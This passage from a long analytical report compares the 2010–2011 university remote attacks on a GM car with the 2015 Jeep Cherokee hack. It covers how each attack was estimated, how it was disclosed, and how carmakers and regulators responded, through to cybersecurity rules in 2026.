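N ≈ (n − 1)(K − 1) / (k − 2)

They entered 2,695 for both n and K, and 21 for k:

2,694 × 2,694 / 19 ≈ 381,980

The standard deviation for this version is

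√[(n − 1)(K − 1)(n − k + 1)(K − k + 1) / ((k − 2)²(k − 3))]

which comes to about 89,400. Adding and subtracting it gave their published range of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. Fortune (2015) reported the upper end of the range on 21 July, before the recall.

FCA recalled 1.4 million vehicles, about three times the top of that range. The paper came out after the recall and includes a note that the estimate "was a bit low". Chance alone does not explain the gap, since even two standard deviations above the estimate is only about 561,000.

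The pair acknowledged that their scan did not quite match the method's assumptions. One mismatch would have made the estimate too high. The method needs two catches, but they described a single session and entered its total twice. Two separate catches of 2,695 vehicles make about 7.3 million possible pairs, while a single catch of that size makes only half as many. If all 21 duplicates came from one catch, the estimated population would be fewer than 200,000.

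Other mismatches would have made the estimate too low. Mark and recapture assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to appear, but a vehicle responded to the scan only when it was on. Vehicles that were mostly parked seldom appeared, while those that spent many hours on the road were more likely to appear, and to appear twice. This raised the number of duplicates and lowered the estimate.

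The recall figure of 1.4 million counted vehicles that might have had the flaw, and nobody had shown that an attacker could reach them all. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) described the recall as covering all possibly affected models, including the 2015 Chrysler 300, Dodge Charger and Dodge Challenger, none of which Valasek and Miller had seen in their scan. Miller treated the recall figure as the number of reachable vehicles when he wrote in 2019 that he and Valasek could have compromised any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room.

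The estimate was rough, but it gave the public a figure in the hundreds of thousands. The university teams had published no such figure. The scan also showed how an attacker could find targets. Finding one particular vehicle would have been slow, and Valasek and Miller thought it might take up to a few hundred devices scanning at once. They pointed out that an attacker who did not care which vehicles were hit could have written a program that spread by itself from one to the next, and they asked readers not to do this.

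### What worked only at low speed

Once they could send messages, the pair could operate the turn signals, door locks and tachometer at any speed, because these respond to ordinary messages. Shutting off the engine or disabling the brakes required diagnostic commands. The brake command worked by releasing the brakes' pressure, a weakness the pair had already found in the Ford. Most of the Jeep's control units ignored diagnostic commands above 5 to 10 mph. An attacker who could forge the car's speed might have got around this limit, but Valasek and Miller did not report doing so.

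Steering was more complicated. The parking system steers the car with ordinary messages that an attacker could in principle forge, but the real parking module keeps sending its own, which conflict with the forged ones. The Toyota's brake unit had acted on whichever message arrived more often, so the pair could control it by flooding the network. The Jeep switched the feature off when it received conflicting messages, so they had to silence the parking module with a diagnostic command before turning the wheel. That command again worked only at low speed. They had put "minimal effort" into this part because their main interest was the remote break-in.

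One serious effect worked at highway speed. According to Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day*, the pair could disengage the transmission so that the accelerator did nothing, and they did this to the journalist on the highway. The paper's list of commands does not include this. Some later accounts overstate the highway attack. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, wrote that the pair had killed the engine on a highway, but the 2015 paper lists engine shutdown among the low-speed functions. Attacks on the brakes and steering also worked only at low speed, so a driver on a highway would still have had both.

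### The 2016 follow-up

A year later, Miller and Valasek got past the speed restriction on the same model of Jeep. *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks*, the summary of their August 2016 talk, acknowledged that safety-critical systems often resist forged messages and promised ways around many of the restrictions. They silenced the control unit that sent the legitimate commands by starting a software update on it. eWeek reported that they did this while the car was stationary, when the speed restriction did not apply, and then drove off.

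With the legitimate unit silent, Miller and Valasek could jerk the steering wheel at speed, make the Jeep accelerate and apply the parking brake. In one test they turned the wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph, according to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*. In another, with Valasek driving and Miller running the attack from the back seat, the Jeep got stuck in a muddy ditch. But they never controlled the main brakes directly, because they did not have the brake module's software to study.

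They did all of this from a laptop inside the car. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reported that the laptop was plugged into the diagnostic port and that the Jeep did not have the 2015 repair. Fiat Chrysler said the pair had found no new remote way in, and that the attack was highly unlikely to work with current software. It added that their methods were costly and slow and required extensive expertise. Miller and Valasek disputed the company's claim that its earlier repairs ruled out a remote version. Karl Koscher, from the university teams, took a similar view. He expected more remote flaws to turn up, and said an attacker who used one to reach the right bus could then use these techniques.

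eWeek found the response more muted than in 2015, even though the researchers and the named car were the same, the lecture hall was full and the effects were more dangerous. So naming the car and showing a frightening film were not enough in 2016 to produce another recall. This is only limited evidence about 2015, however. Besides lacking a remote route, the new attack targeted a car whose known remote flaw the company had already repaired, so Fiat Chrysler had much less left to fix.

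### The two attacks side by side

| | University teams, 2010–2011 | Jeep Cherokee, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Diagnostic port, then mechanic's tool, compact disc, Bluetooth and a telephone call | Wi-Fi hotspot and cellular data connection |
| Range | Anywhere with cellular coverage | Anywhere on Sprint's US network |
| Functions reached | Brakes (locked or disabled), engine, lights, locks, dashboard, location, cabin audio; not steering | Steering, brakes, engine, transmission, lights, locks, dashboard, radio, location |
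| Speed | Brakes disabled on a runway at up to 40 mph, by a laptop in the car | Brakes, steering and engine at 5–10 mph or less; transmission on a highway |
| Cars affected | One model, two cars tested; no estimate of the total | Sixteen combinations of model and year seen; 292,000 to 471,000 estimated; 1.4 million recalled |
| Details published | General method; no car name or attack code | Car name, code and messages |

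The university teams' attack on the brakes was stronger than the Jeep attack. They used a laptop to disable the brakes at speeds where the command would not have worked on the Jeep, and later gained access to the same network in the car by telephone call. They had also found more ways into a car. A driver would not have noticed the call, whereas the Jeep's head unit had to restart. Checkoway and colleagues could also send instructions to a compromised car by FM radio or through the receiver for its tyre-pressure sensors.

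The 2011 and 2015 attacks had about the same range, since both teams could reach a car in another state without any action by its driver. In July 2015, the CERT Coordination Center's notice about the Jeep referred readers to the 2011 paper as similar research that included successful remote control of a car.

The earlier result was weaker in three respects. The university teams could not steer their car, did not indicate how many cars were vulnerable, and published too little for outsiders to check or repeat the attack. In 2015 even Valasek and Miller believed that the car in the university papers was a Chevrolet Malibu rather than an Impala.

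The Jeep attack was also much easier to repeat than the telephone call. Anyone on Sprint's network could run commands on the head unit, and could find more vehicles to attack by scanning from a Sprint phone. Altering the second chip's software still took expertise, but Valasek and Miller were about to publish how they had done it. NHTSA had technical grounds for judging an attack on the Jeep more likely, even though the university teams had done more to the brakes of a moving car.

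## What the carmakers and regulators did after each disclosure

General Motors (GM) took more than four years to repair the flaw that the university teams had reported to it privately. FCA released a repair nine months after Miller and Valasek's first private report, five days before the magazine article about the Jeep, and announced a recall three days after the article. Because the repair came out before the article, publicity cannot explain all of the difference. The university papers also had effects that took years to appear.

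### General Motors' slow repair

The university researchers approached the car industry before they published their first paper, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award for Paper* (2020). In 2010 they told GM and NHTSA that they had broken into a GM car's OnStar unit, according to SC Media's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control*. The same flaw left millions of GM cars with eighth-generation OnStar equipment vulnerable.

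GM first tried to solve the problem in the cellular network. In 2011 it worked with Verizon to stop OnStar units from connecting to any internet address except GM's own servers, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised to find that their car was vulnerable to remote hacking all these years*. The block failed, and Softpedia could not explain why. If it had worked, it would have stopped the researchers' telephone attack from downloading its main program over the internet, but it would not have fixed the flaw that let the caller in.

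GM's other attempts to fix the flaw left some vehicles vulnerable, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*. In November 2014 GM began sending an over-the-air update, without publicising the repair. Softpedia dates the update to early 2015. Both dates could be right if GM updated its cars over several months.

The evidence for this history is thin. SC Media took its account from WIRED, and the other outlets appear to have relied on WIRED's reporting and GM's statements. GM did not recall the cars, so it never had to file the report that a recall requires. FCA later became the first carmaker to recall vehicles over a cybersecurity problem, according to an Associated Press report cited in UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms*.

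GM blamed its own organisation for the delay. In a statement quoted in Bitdefender's *Millions of General Motors cars were vulnerable to hackers*, the company said that five years earlier it "was not structured optimally to fully address the concern". It said this was no longer true, and in 2015 it fixed a flaw in its OnStar phone app within a couple of days. But an app is much easier to update than a control unit in a car, so comparing the two repair times is not a fair way to measure how much GM had improved.

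NHTSA did not ask GM for a recall. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later asked why NHTSA had treated two such similar demonstrations differently. According to GAO's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), NHTSA officials could not confirm the reason because staff had changed since 2011, though they noted that the Jeep researchers had planned to publish more details. When the university teams first approached NHTSA, it had no staff with expertise in computer security, according to the Allen School. Savage recalled that its officials were "very unsure what to do with us".

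### What Fiat Chrysler knew before the article

Miller and Valasek used an open port on the Jeep's radio that FCA knew about before they reported it. In the chronology it filed with the recall, FCA US wrote that an outside company had found the weakness in January 2014 during a penetration test, a simulated attack meant to expose flaws. It added that the port had been left open unintentionally and that the radio's firewall was wide open by default.

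The radio's supplier began work on improvements immediately, and about six months later, in July 2014, FCA started closing the port in newly built 2015 models. FCA did not offer the same protection to owners of 2013 and 2014 vehicles until July 2015, about eighteen months after the supplier began work, when it combined all the improvements in a single update.

FCA US gave the same discovery date in a second chronology that August. In neither filing did the company mention that Miller and Valasek had been reporting problems to it privately. Those reports are known from the timeline that Valasek and Miller published in their paper, which can be combined with the dates that FCA and NHTSA recorded:

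| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A penetration test finds the open port |
| July 2014 | FCA begins closing the port in new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek tell FCA about the exposed service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can reprogram the chip that sends CAN messages, and say they will present their findings in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is reachable over the cellular network |
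| 15 July 2015 | FCA tells NHTSA that it plans a notice to dealers and letters to owners |
| 16 July 2015 | FCA releases the software update |
| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July 2015 | WIRED publishes its article; NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–23 July 2015 | Sprint tests a block on the port and extends it nationwide |
| 23 July 2015 | FCA decides on a recall and files its report |
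| 24 July 2015 | FCA announces the recall; NHTSA opens an inquiry into it |

Valasek and Miller date Sprint's block to 24 July, but FCA US wrote that Sprint finished the work on 23 July.

### Months of private notice and three days of publicity

The Jeep case seems to allow a simple comparison of private and public disclosure, because the same two researchers reported flaws in the same vehicles to the same company, first privately and then publicly. FCA recalled no vehicles during nine months of private reports, but three days after the article it had announced a recall of 1.4 million, and Sprint had closed the route that an attacker could use from anywhere in the country.

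The May report weakens this comparison, because FCA first learned from it that the attack worked at any distance. Until then, Miller and Valasek had told FCA about a service that an attacker could reach only over Wi-Fi, at close range. In its recall report, FCA US said about 3% of owners subscribed to the hotspot. A flaw with those limits would not have seemed to need an emergency response, even after the researchers reported in March that they could send commands to the rest of the car. The May report came only seven to twelve weeks before Sprint's block, depending on its exact date, so the fairer comparison is between two or three months of private notice and three days of publicity.

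The January 2014 penetration test partly restores the case against private notice. FCA had known for eighteen months that a radio with a built-in cellular connection accepted commands from strangers, and had considered the problem serious enough to correct in new vehicles. FCA's chronology does not show whether the testers had tried the port over the cellular network, or whether anyone at the company had realised that an intruder could get from the radio to the brakes. If neither had happened, FCA may have thought the flaw was minor.

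FCA also released its update before the article, so the article cannot have prompted the repair itself, though the prospect of publicity may have. FCA had known since March that the researchers would present their work in August, and it released the update a few weeks before their talk. GM had no such date to prepare for after the 2011 paper came out. The Jeep case therefore does not show how quickly FCA would have acted on a report that was going to stay private.

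Sprint's block is better evidence that the article mattered. The block required no new software in the vehicles and no action by their owners. Sprint tested it in one market the day after the article and introduced it nationwide the day after that. If the work took only two days, Sprint could have done it in May. But neither company has said publicly when the work began, and Sprint may have started before the article appeared.

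It is harder to tell what prompted the recall. FCA first told NHTSA about its planned update on 15 July and gave the agency more technical details two days later. NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July and asked for a recall on 21 July, the day the article appeared. The agency may have been responding to the report, the article or both, and it was also in dispute with FCA over earlier recalls at the time.

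FCA US objected that the recall was unnecessary. In its chronology, the company wrote that NHTSA requested it on 21 July even though closing cellular access had removed all known long-range risk. But by the company's own dates, Sprint did not test the closure until 22 July. When NHTSA made its request, most of the vehicles on the road still had the flaw and an attacker could still reach them.

FCA continued to play down the danger after agreeing to the recall. In its *Statement* (2015), FCA US again denied that there was a defect and said the attack had required extensive technical knowledge and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. This revived the physical-access objection in a misleading form, because although Miller and Valasek had needed a Jeep to study, an attacker who had learned from it did not need to touch anyone else's. In the same statement, FCA announced a new engineering team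 to improve how it developed and integrated software.

### Checking whether the repairs worked

The recall allowed NHTSA to check FCA's work. On 24 July the agency opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall covers the right vehicles and fixes the problem. Engineers at its test centre in Ohio re-created the Jeep attack. They told GAO that this had let them determine that FCA's first steps had not contained the problem and that the company had to do more.

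NHTSA's inquiry also examined whether FCA had missed any vehicles. On 3 August the company confirmed that certain Jeep Renegades had the same flaw and recalled another 7,810 vehicles. NHTSA found that FCA's other models with Uconnect radios lacked the built-in wireless connections that created the risk. An outside security evaluation found further weaknesses, which Sprint or FCA fixed. NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016 after concluding that the repairs appeared to have removed the flaws that could let a remote attacker affect the vehicle's controls.

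No comparable public record exists for GM's repair. GM's first attempt also failed, and the company took more than three more years to finish the repair. A recall might have prompted NHTSA to test it, as the Jeep recall did, but NHTSA probably could not have done so in 2011 because it did not yet have a cybersecurity research programme.

The publicity also prompted owners to report suspected hacking. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports in which owners said hacking had caused, or might have caused, thefts or strange behaviour by their cars. Owners submitted 26 of these after the article appeared. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, three involved stalled engines, and one involved unintended acceleration. The agency did not confirm hacking in any of them.

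The recall took much longer than the block. FCA began notifying owners on 25 August 2015, and FCA US reported in April 2016 that about three-quarters of the vehicles had received the fix. The figure reached 96% that October. GM's system had an advantage because it could eventually repair cars without relying on owners to install an update from a USB drive.

### The longer influence of the university papers

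The university researchers judge their influence by different results. Savage said in 2020 that before their work no carmaker had considered security a critical function, and that this had changed "remarkably quickly as a result of our work". According to Softpedia, Koscher watched GM take almost five years over one repair and became convinced that researchers have to go public. Both could be right, since a company can hire security staff long before it repairs the cars it has already sold.

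Most claims about the papers' long-term influence come mainly from the universities, often in announcements of awards the team won. The universities credit the papers with changes at GM, NHTSA, the carmakers' standards body and the Pentagon's research agency. Other evidence supports the dates of many of these changes but rarely shows what caused them.

UC San Diego says the papers led GM to appoint a vice president of product security to lead a new division. The Allen School calls GM's security team a direct result of the research. GM confirmed in 2015 that it had reorganised, and by then it had a chief product cybersecurity officer. The researchers' claim to have influenced GM is plausible, since GM had received their findings and struggled with them for years. They are less well placed to know why other companies hired security staff.

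NHTSA set up an Electronic Systems Safety Research Division in January 2012, five months after the second paper, and White credits the research with its creation. NHTSA officials told GAO they had reorganised because they recognised cybersecurity as a safety concern. But the division also studied automated vehicles and the reliability of electronics, so hacking was not the only reason to create it. In July 2015 it had only five full-time staff for all three subjects, and NHTSA spent about $0.9 million on vehicle cybersecurity that fiscal year.

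The claims about standards are less accurate. UC San Diego states that the Society of Automotive Engineers, now SAE International, "quickly issued" the first standards for car cybersecurity. SAE formed two task forces in 2012, but GAO dates their first publication, a guidebook called J3061, to January 2016, more than four years after the second university paper and six months after the Jeep recall. The Allen School describes a set of standards that all carmakers follow, but the guidebook offered a framework and guiding principles.

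The best outside evidence of early influence comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. In February 2012 it presented plans for a programme to make vehicles and other machines much harder to hack. A slide on remote attacks in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) credits the 2010 university paper. The slides date from only six months after the second paper, so DARPA was not giving credit in hindsight to explain a success. They also show pipelines, medical devices and aircraft, which suggests that cars were one of several reasons for the programme. Its ground-vehicle team included General Motors, according to AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics. GM was therefore helping to research hack-resistant vehicles while millions of its own cars were still unrepaired.

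The programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, later discussed both car attacks in *The HACMS program* (2017). They described the university work at length and wrote that the Jeep demonstration "did not show any fundamentally new security issues", although it led to the recall. Military researchers had evidently found the earlier papers persuasive even without a named car or a frightening film. DARPA's own later history of the programme, *HACMS*, does not mention the car research, so the managers' paper and the 2012 slides are the better evidence for the connection between the research and the programme.

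DARPA also helped pay for Miller and Valasek's earlier work, with a grant in 2012 for tools to attack and study cars and another in 2013 to help researchers who could not afford to buy a car. NHTSA later used some of the tools for its own tests. Miller and Valasek wrote that in 2012 they had assumed a remote attack was possible because the university teams had already shown it. They also thanked Koscher in their 2015 paper. The Jeep demonstration was partly a result of the university research, and both deserve credit for some of the changes that followed.

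Carmakers could not have made the most important changes to their cars quickly. Several companies and experts told GAO that carmakers design a vehicle about five years before they begin selling it. Any protections in a 2015 model would therefore have reflected what its designers knew in about 2010. Most of the available defences also had to be included during design and could not be added to cars already on the road. Koscher said in 2020 that lessons from the research had reached new vehicle platforms that were "just now rolling off the assembly line". The lack of visibly safer cars by 2015 is therefore weak evidence that carmakers had ignored the papers.

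Kohno acknowledged that it was hard to measure what would have happened without the research. Carmakers were connecting more of their systems every year, and other researchers might have found the same weaknesses. Some of the work that looks like a response to the university papers had also begun before them. Several carmakers told GAO that they had been separating critical systems from entertainment systems for at least seven years. One German company had started in the late 1990s, originally to keep its systems stable rather than to stop attackers.

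### What the Jeep changed and what was already under way

The bill most closely associated with the Jeep article was written before the article appeared. The Security and Privacy in Your Car Act, or SPY Car Act, reached the Senate on 21 July 2015, the day the article was published. It would have required carmakers to meet government cybersecurity standards and NHTSA to set up a "cyber dashboard" showing buyers how well each company protected their security and privacy. The article may have drawn more attention to the bill, but Congress never passed it.

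The plan for an industry system to share information about attacks also predated the Jeep demonstration. NHTSA published a study in October 2014 of how an information-sharing centre might work for carmakers, and urged company executives to create one. The Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or Auto-ISAC, began operating at the end of 2015. At first it admitted only carmakers, so that competitors could get used to sharing information, though many of the flaws were in suppliers' software. The Jeep demonstration may have made companies more willing to join.

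Much of NHTSA's work on vehicle security also began before the Jeep recall. A 2012 law had directed the agency to examine whether vehicle electronics needed safety standards, including standards to prevent unauthorised access. In October 2014, NHTSA asked for public comments and published a summary of security practices in other industries. It announced its proposed guidance for carmakers on 24 October 2016 in *U.S. DOT issues Federal guidance to the automotive industry* (2016). The guidance came after the recall but grew out of the agency's earlier research.

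After FCA insisted that its vehicles had no defect, NHTSA set out to explain when a security flaw should lead to a recall. Officials told GAO that the disagreement over the Jeep had underscored the need for such guidance. Carmakers had an interest in it too, since they otherwise had to infer the agency's policy from its individual decisions. But the April 2016 draft and the final bulletin showed that NHTSA had postponed the question of cybersecurity.

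The Jeep demonstration may also have hastened the spread of over-the-air updates. In January 2016 Savage predicted that every carmaker without remote updates would soon announce them, because "the cost of not having it is just too great", according to UC San Diego's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*. FCA's mailing of more than a million USB drives was an example of that cost. But two months later GAO reported that only a few carmakers had the technology, and that only Tesla could update all of a car's systems across its whole fleet.

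### The rules in 2026

International standards developed slowly. German carmakers were already working on a cybersecurity standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) when they spoke to GAO in July 2015. By that November, ISO and SAE had agreed to write one together, building on SAE's guidebook. They published it as ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021, ten years after the second university paper. It sets out how companies should manage cybersecurity from a vehicle's design until the end of its life, without prescribing particular technologies.

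UN Regulation 155 makes similar requirements legally binding in the countries that apply it. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. A carmaker must show the authorities that it has a system for managing cyber risks before they approve a new type of vehicle. The European Union began applying the regulation to new types in July 2022 and to all newly built vehicles in July 2024.

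In the United States, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards without needing advance government approval, and NHTSA tests some of the vehicles afterwards. In 2016, NHTSA officials did not expect to decide before 2018 whether cybersecurity needed a binding standard. The agency revised its cybersecurity guidance in 2022 but kept it voluntary. In 2026, a carmaker needs official approval of its cybersecurity management to sell new models in the European Union, while NHTSA still relies on voluntary guidance and its power to seek a recall after someone finds a dangerous flaw.

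The university papers moved carmakers less in the sense that they did not lead to a prompt repair, a warning to owners, a recall or a public check on whether the repair worked, while the Jeep demonstration led to all four. The claim does not hold for research programmes or the start of work on standards, much of which followed the papers within a year. It probably does not hold for GM's security staff either, though the main evidence comes from the researchers and their universities. The Jeep demonstration did not bring the United States the binding rules that the SPY Car Act would have required, and Europe's rules came too late to credit to one event.

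## Withholding the car's name and the attack's details

The university teams left out of their papers the car's name and the code and messages that someone else would need to repeat the attacks. Miller and Valasek published all of this for the Jeep. Owners need the name to find out whether their car is at risk, but they have no use for the code. An attacker who knows the name still has most of the work to do, unless somebody else has published the code.

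### Why the team did not name the car

Tadayoshi Kohno, who led the University of Washington's half of the team, told UC San Diego in 2020 that the researchers had seen "an industry-wide issue and not specific to a particular manufacturer". They also hoped to form lasting partnerships with carmakers, which gave them a motive to avoid embarrassing a company, though Kohno did not give this as a reason for withholding the name.

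Kohno's reason fits the 2010 paper better than the 2011 one. The 2010 paper was largely about the CAN bus, which does not check who sent a message in any car that uses it. The telephone attack in the 2011 paper depended on mistakes in the code that connected Airbiquity's modem software to one telematics unit. Other carmakers used the same modem software, but the team did not examine the connecting code in those carmakers' cars and could not know whether it contained the same mistakes.

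Checkoway and colleagues named Airbiquity and its product, aqLink, in which they had found no fault. They did not name the carmaker or the supplier of the faulty code that used aqLink incorrectly.

Later research supported the university teams' general claim. Miller and Valasek could release the brakes of a Ford and then of a Jeep, much as the teams had done in their car. But researchers can make a general claim and still name the car, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep.

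### How well the disguise worked

The 2011 paper contained some clues to the car's identity. Checkoway and colleagues described a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units, satellite radio and a telematics unit, and put that year's production of the model at between 100,000 and 200,000. Valasek and Miller guessed that it was a 2009 Malibu, which was the right manufacturer and year but the wrong model.

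Other specialists could also work out which company was involved. *DARPA OnStar Vulnerability Analysis*, by the security firm NCC Group, discusses a *60 Minutes* report in which DARPA took control of a Chevrolet Impala through OnStar without revealing the technical details. NCC Group concluded that the method had most likely come from the 2010 academic research, because a DARPA presentation had mentioned academics who took over a car through Bluetooth and OnStar. The University of Washington's computer science school later described the televised demonstration as its own in a news item titled *Wired magazine*.

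Ordinary readers had far fewer clues to the car's identity. Niedermeyer (2010), in *Could Someone Hack Into Your Car?*, told car enthusiasts that the electronic systems in "your car" made it vulnerable, whatever they drove. The following March, the headline of Rashid (2011), *GM’s OnStar, Ford Sync, MP3, Bluetooth Possible Attack Vectors for Cars*, named both companies' systems, so it would have given an Impala owner no more reason to worry than a Ford owner. Withholding the car's name therefore concealed the model better from owners than from security specialists, the people most capable of repeating the attack.

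### What people could not do without the name

Owners could not look up the flaw or ask for a repair. In their 2016 notice, the FBI and NHTSA advised drivers to check for recalls by vehicle identification number at least twice a year, install software updates, and report suspected hacking. An Impala owner who followed this advice in 2011 would have found no recall or update. An owner whose car behaved strangely would have had no reason to connect the problem with a known flaw.

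Knowing the car's name would have given owners only limited protection, because GM had no repair to offer. They could have had the telematics unit disconnected, but would then have lost its automatic call for help after a crash. People about to buy a car would have benefited more, since they could have chosen another model.

Checkoway and colleagues had broken into a mechanic's tool over a network. The tool worked with all of the manufacturer's current models, and a workshop that knew it had one could have moved it to a separate network the same afternoon. GM was free to warn its dealers privately, but a mechanic who read the paper could not tell whether it described the tool in their own workshop.

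Without the car's name, investors could not tell which company's risk to reassess, and lawyers had no company to sue. Koscher wrote in 2014 that attackers who exploit a device on a massive scale can irreparably damage its manufacturer's reputation. He thought this had nearly happened to Microsoft shortly before it announced its Trustworthy Computing initiative, a company-wide effort to improve security. Fear of such damage can motivate a company before any attack happens, but the motive is weaker if customers do not know whose product has the flaw.

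Withholding the car's name hindered legislators and their advisers less, because they could write general rules without knowing which car the team had tested. CAESS, the two universities' joint car-security research centre, records that the team prepared an early version of the 2011 paper for a National Academy of Sciences committee on electronic vehicle controls and unintended acceleration. The committee met in March 2011, five months before the conference. The missing name was more of a hindrance to a legislator who wanted to ask a company's executives why they had not repaired a particular flaw.

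Withholding the name could have made other carmakers either more or less likely to act. None of them could assure the public that the problem was a competitor's, and each had some reason to examine its own cars, but none had to answer for the flaw. In UC San Diego's *Computer scientists honored for their work discovering that cars are vulnerable* (2021), Kohno said he felt that neighbouring industries had seen what happened to carmakers and acted to avoid the same thing, though he added that the effect was hard to measure.

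The researchers told GM about the flaw privately, so it had what it needed to begin a repair, but leaving its name out of the paper spared it questions from everyone else. Checkoway and colleagues ended their paper by reporting that they had informed the relevant companies and officials, and that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed", but readers could not check this. GM did not start sending out its repair for the telephone flaw until more than three years later. If the paper had named GM, a reporter could have called the company in 2012 and asked whether the repair was ready.

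### Publication as a reason for a recall

The researchers told NHTSA in 2010 that the car was GM's, so withholding its name from the papers cannot explain why the agency did not seek a recall. Withholding the attack's details might, because the FBI and NHTSA later listed the Jeep researchers' upcoming publication among the reasons for that car's recall, saying it made an attack more likely.

The notice also mentioned control of critical systems and the number of vehicles, and GM's flaw was at least as serious as the Jeep's in both respects. An intruder could disable the brakes at higher speeds than in the Jeep, and millions of GM cars had the vulnerable equipment. By the agency's reasoning, the main difference was therefore the likelihood of an attack, which the university teams had kept low by withholding their code.

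The telephone attack had required difficult analysis, but the team had reduced it to a sound file. Anyone with that file and a description of how to get past the car's authentication challenge would have needed little of the team's skill. By keeping both private, the researchers made an attack less likely and also weakened what NHTSA would later define as the case for a recall.

NHTSA may never have reasoned this way about GM, though. It explained its thinking only in 2016, when discussing a different car, and its officials could not confirm then why it had treated the two cases differently. They mentioned that the Jeep researchers planned to publish, which fits the explanation, but they may have arrived at this reason afterwards.

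Publication was only part of the case for the Jeep recall. Sprint blocked the long-range route before Miller and Valasek's paper came out, but the FBI and NHTSA wrote that the recall was still necessary because an attacker could exploit other flaws at short range, which for Wi-Fi meant within about 100 feet. The university teams had also found short-range routes into GM's car, including one through Bluetooth.

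A regulator that treats planned publication as evidence of danger gives researchers an incentive to publicize attacks. Keeping an attack secret makes owners safer in the short run but gives the regulator less reason to act, while scheduling a conference talk increases both the danger to owners and the pressure on the regulator. A regulator could avoid this by asking how much harm a capable attacker could do without the researchers' help. By that test, the GM flaw would have looked urgent in 2011.

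### Named cars that led to no recall

Miller and Valasek's earlier work helps test how much naming the car mattered. In 2013 they named the Ford Escape and Toyota Prius they had attacked by laptop, and released their tools and the exact messages they had sent. They wanted more researchers to enter the field, and later complained that the university papers had neither documented the attacks in detail nor identified the car. In a survey that IOActive (2014) published, they named the Jeep Cherokee as one of the cars that looked easiest to hack.

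| Work | Remote attack shown? | Car named? | Details published | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University teams, 2010–2011 | Yes, in 2011 | No | General method | No |
| Ford Escape and Toyota Prius, 2013 | No | Yes | Tools and exact messages | No |
| Survey of car designs, 2014 | No attack | Yes | Comparison of designs | No |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Code and messages, after the recall | Yes |
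| Jeep Cherokee, 2016 | No | Yes | New methods of attack | No |

Naming a car was not enough to move carmakers. Toyota could dismiss the 2013 attack because the researchers had been sitting in the car, and the 2014 survey compared designs on paper. Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible* that the "big difference" between the Jeep attack and the pair's earlier work was that the Jeep attack was remote.

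His explanation accounts for the difference between the Jeep and the Ford or Toyota, but not between the Jeep and the Impala, since the university teams had also shown a remote attack on the Impala. The only recall followed the only demonstration that combined a remote attack with a named car. This fits the idea that both were necessary, but it is a single case, and the Jeep differed from the Impala in other ways too. The table includes no remote attack where the car was named but the attack's details stayed private, so it can't be used to separate the effect of naming the car from the effect of the coming publication.

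### The case for keeping quiet

The university researchers had good reason to withhold the car's name and the attack's details, because GM had no fix to offer owners. GM tried to block the attack in the cellular network but failed, and its repair took until 2014 or 2015. If the team had named the Impala in August 2011, millions of owners might have spent three years driving cars with a publicly known flaw that they could not fix. In the Jeep case, FCA released its update before the article appeared, and Sprint could close the long-range route within days.

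That estimate assumes that GM would have worked no faster under public pressure. It might well have worked faster, since executives could have assigned more people to the problem. But parts of the job could not be hurried much. GM had to find a way to update cars it had not designed to receive such a repair easily, and it could not have done that within a week, even with more people.

The danger from attackers is also hard to estimate. With the car's name, a skilled attacker would have known which car to buy and which company's code to study, but would still have had to decode Airbiquity's modem signals and risk ruining expensive parts. Checkoway and colleagues ruined numerous CD players while developing one of their programs.

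Withholding the attack's details is easier to defend than withholding the car's name. Owners could do nothing useful with the code, and publishing it would have saved an attacker most of the work. Naming the car would have given attackers a modest advantage, which the team had to weigh against the interests of owners, buyers and dealers, and reasonable people could have decided either way.

The defence of withholding the car's name and the attack's details supports a delay rather than indefinite silence. Miller and Valasek also gave FCA private notice, but they told it when they would publish. The university researchers could have told GM in 2010 that they would identify the car after a year or two. GM would have had time to prepare a repair and a deadline for finishing it, and owners would have learned of the flaw before 2015.

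### Attacks outside the laboratory

The case for secrecy would have been much stronger if criminals had been waiting to attack a vulnerable car. The researchers knew of no attacks in 2010 or 2011, and few have come to light since. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019) counted more than half a dozen high-profile hacks of connected cars and described all of them as benign demonstrations. Consumer Watchdog is a campaign group, and the same report warned of an attack that could kill about 3,000 people, so the group had every reason to mention any malicious hack it knew of.

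In *Research Only?*, a more recent talk, Savage made the same observation about a longer period. Over the previous fifteen years, researchers had remotely taken over several unmodified cars, in some cases controlling the brakes and steering, but there was little evidence that anyone had done so maliciously. Savage, who studies the economics of cybercrime, asked what makes hacking attractive in some fields and not in others, and what might change that for cars.

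The 2011 paper found clear motives only for theft and surveillance, which suggests part of an answer. A computer criminal can usually sell stolen data or demand a ransom. It is less obvious how anyone would profit from causing a crash, and the Jeep attack had taken two specialists many months. Savage's point about motives is therefore plausible, though it offers little reassurance about a government or a terrorist group, which would not need to profit.

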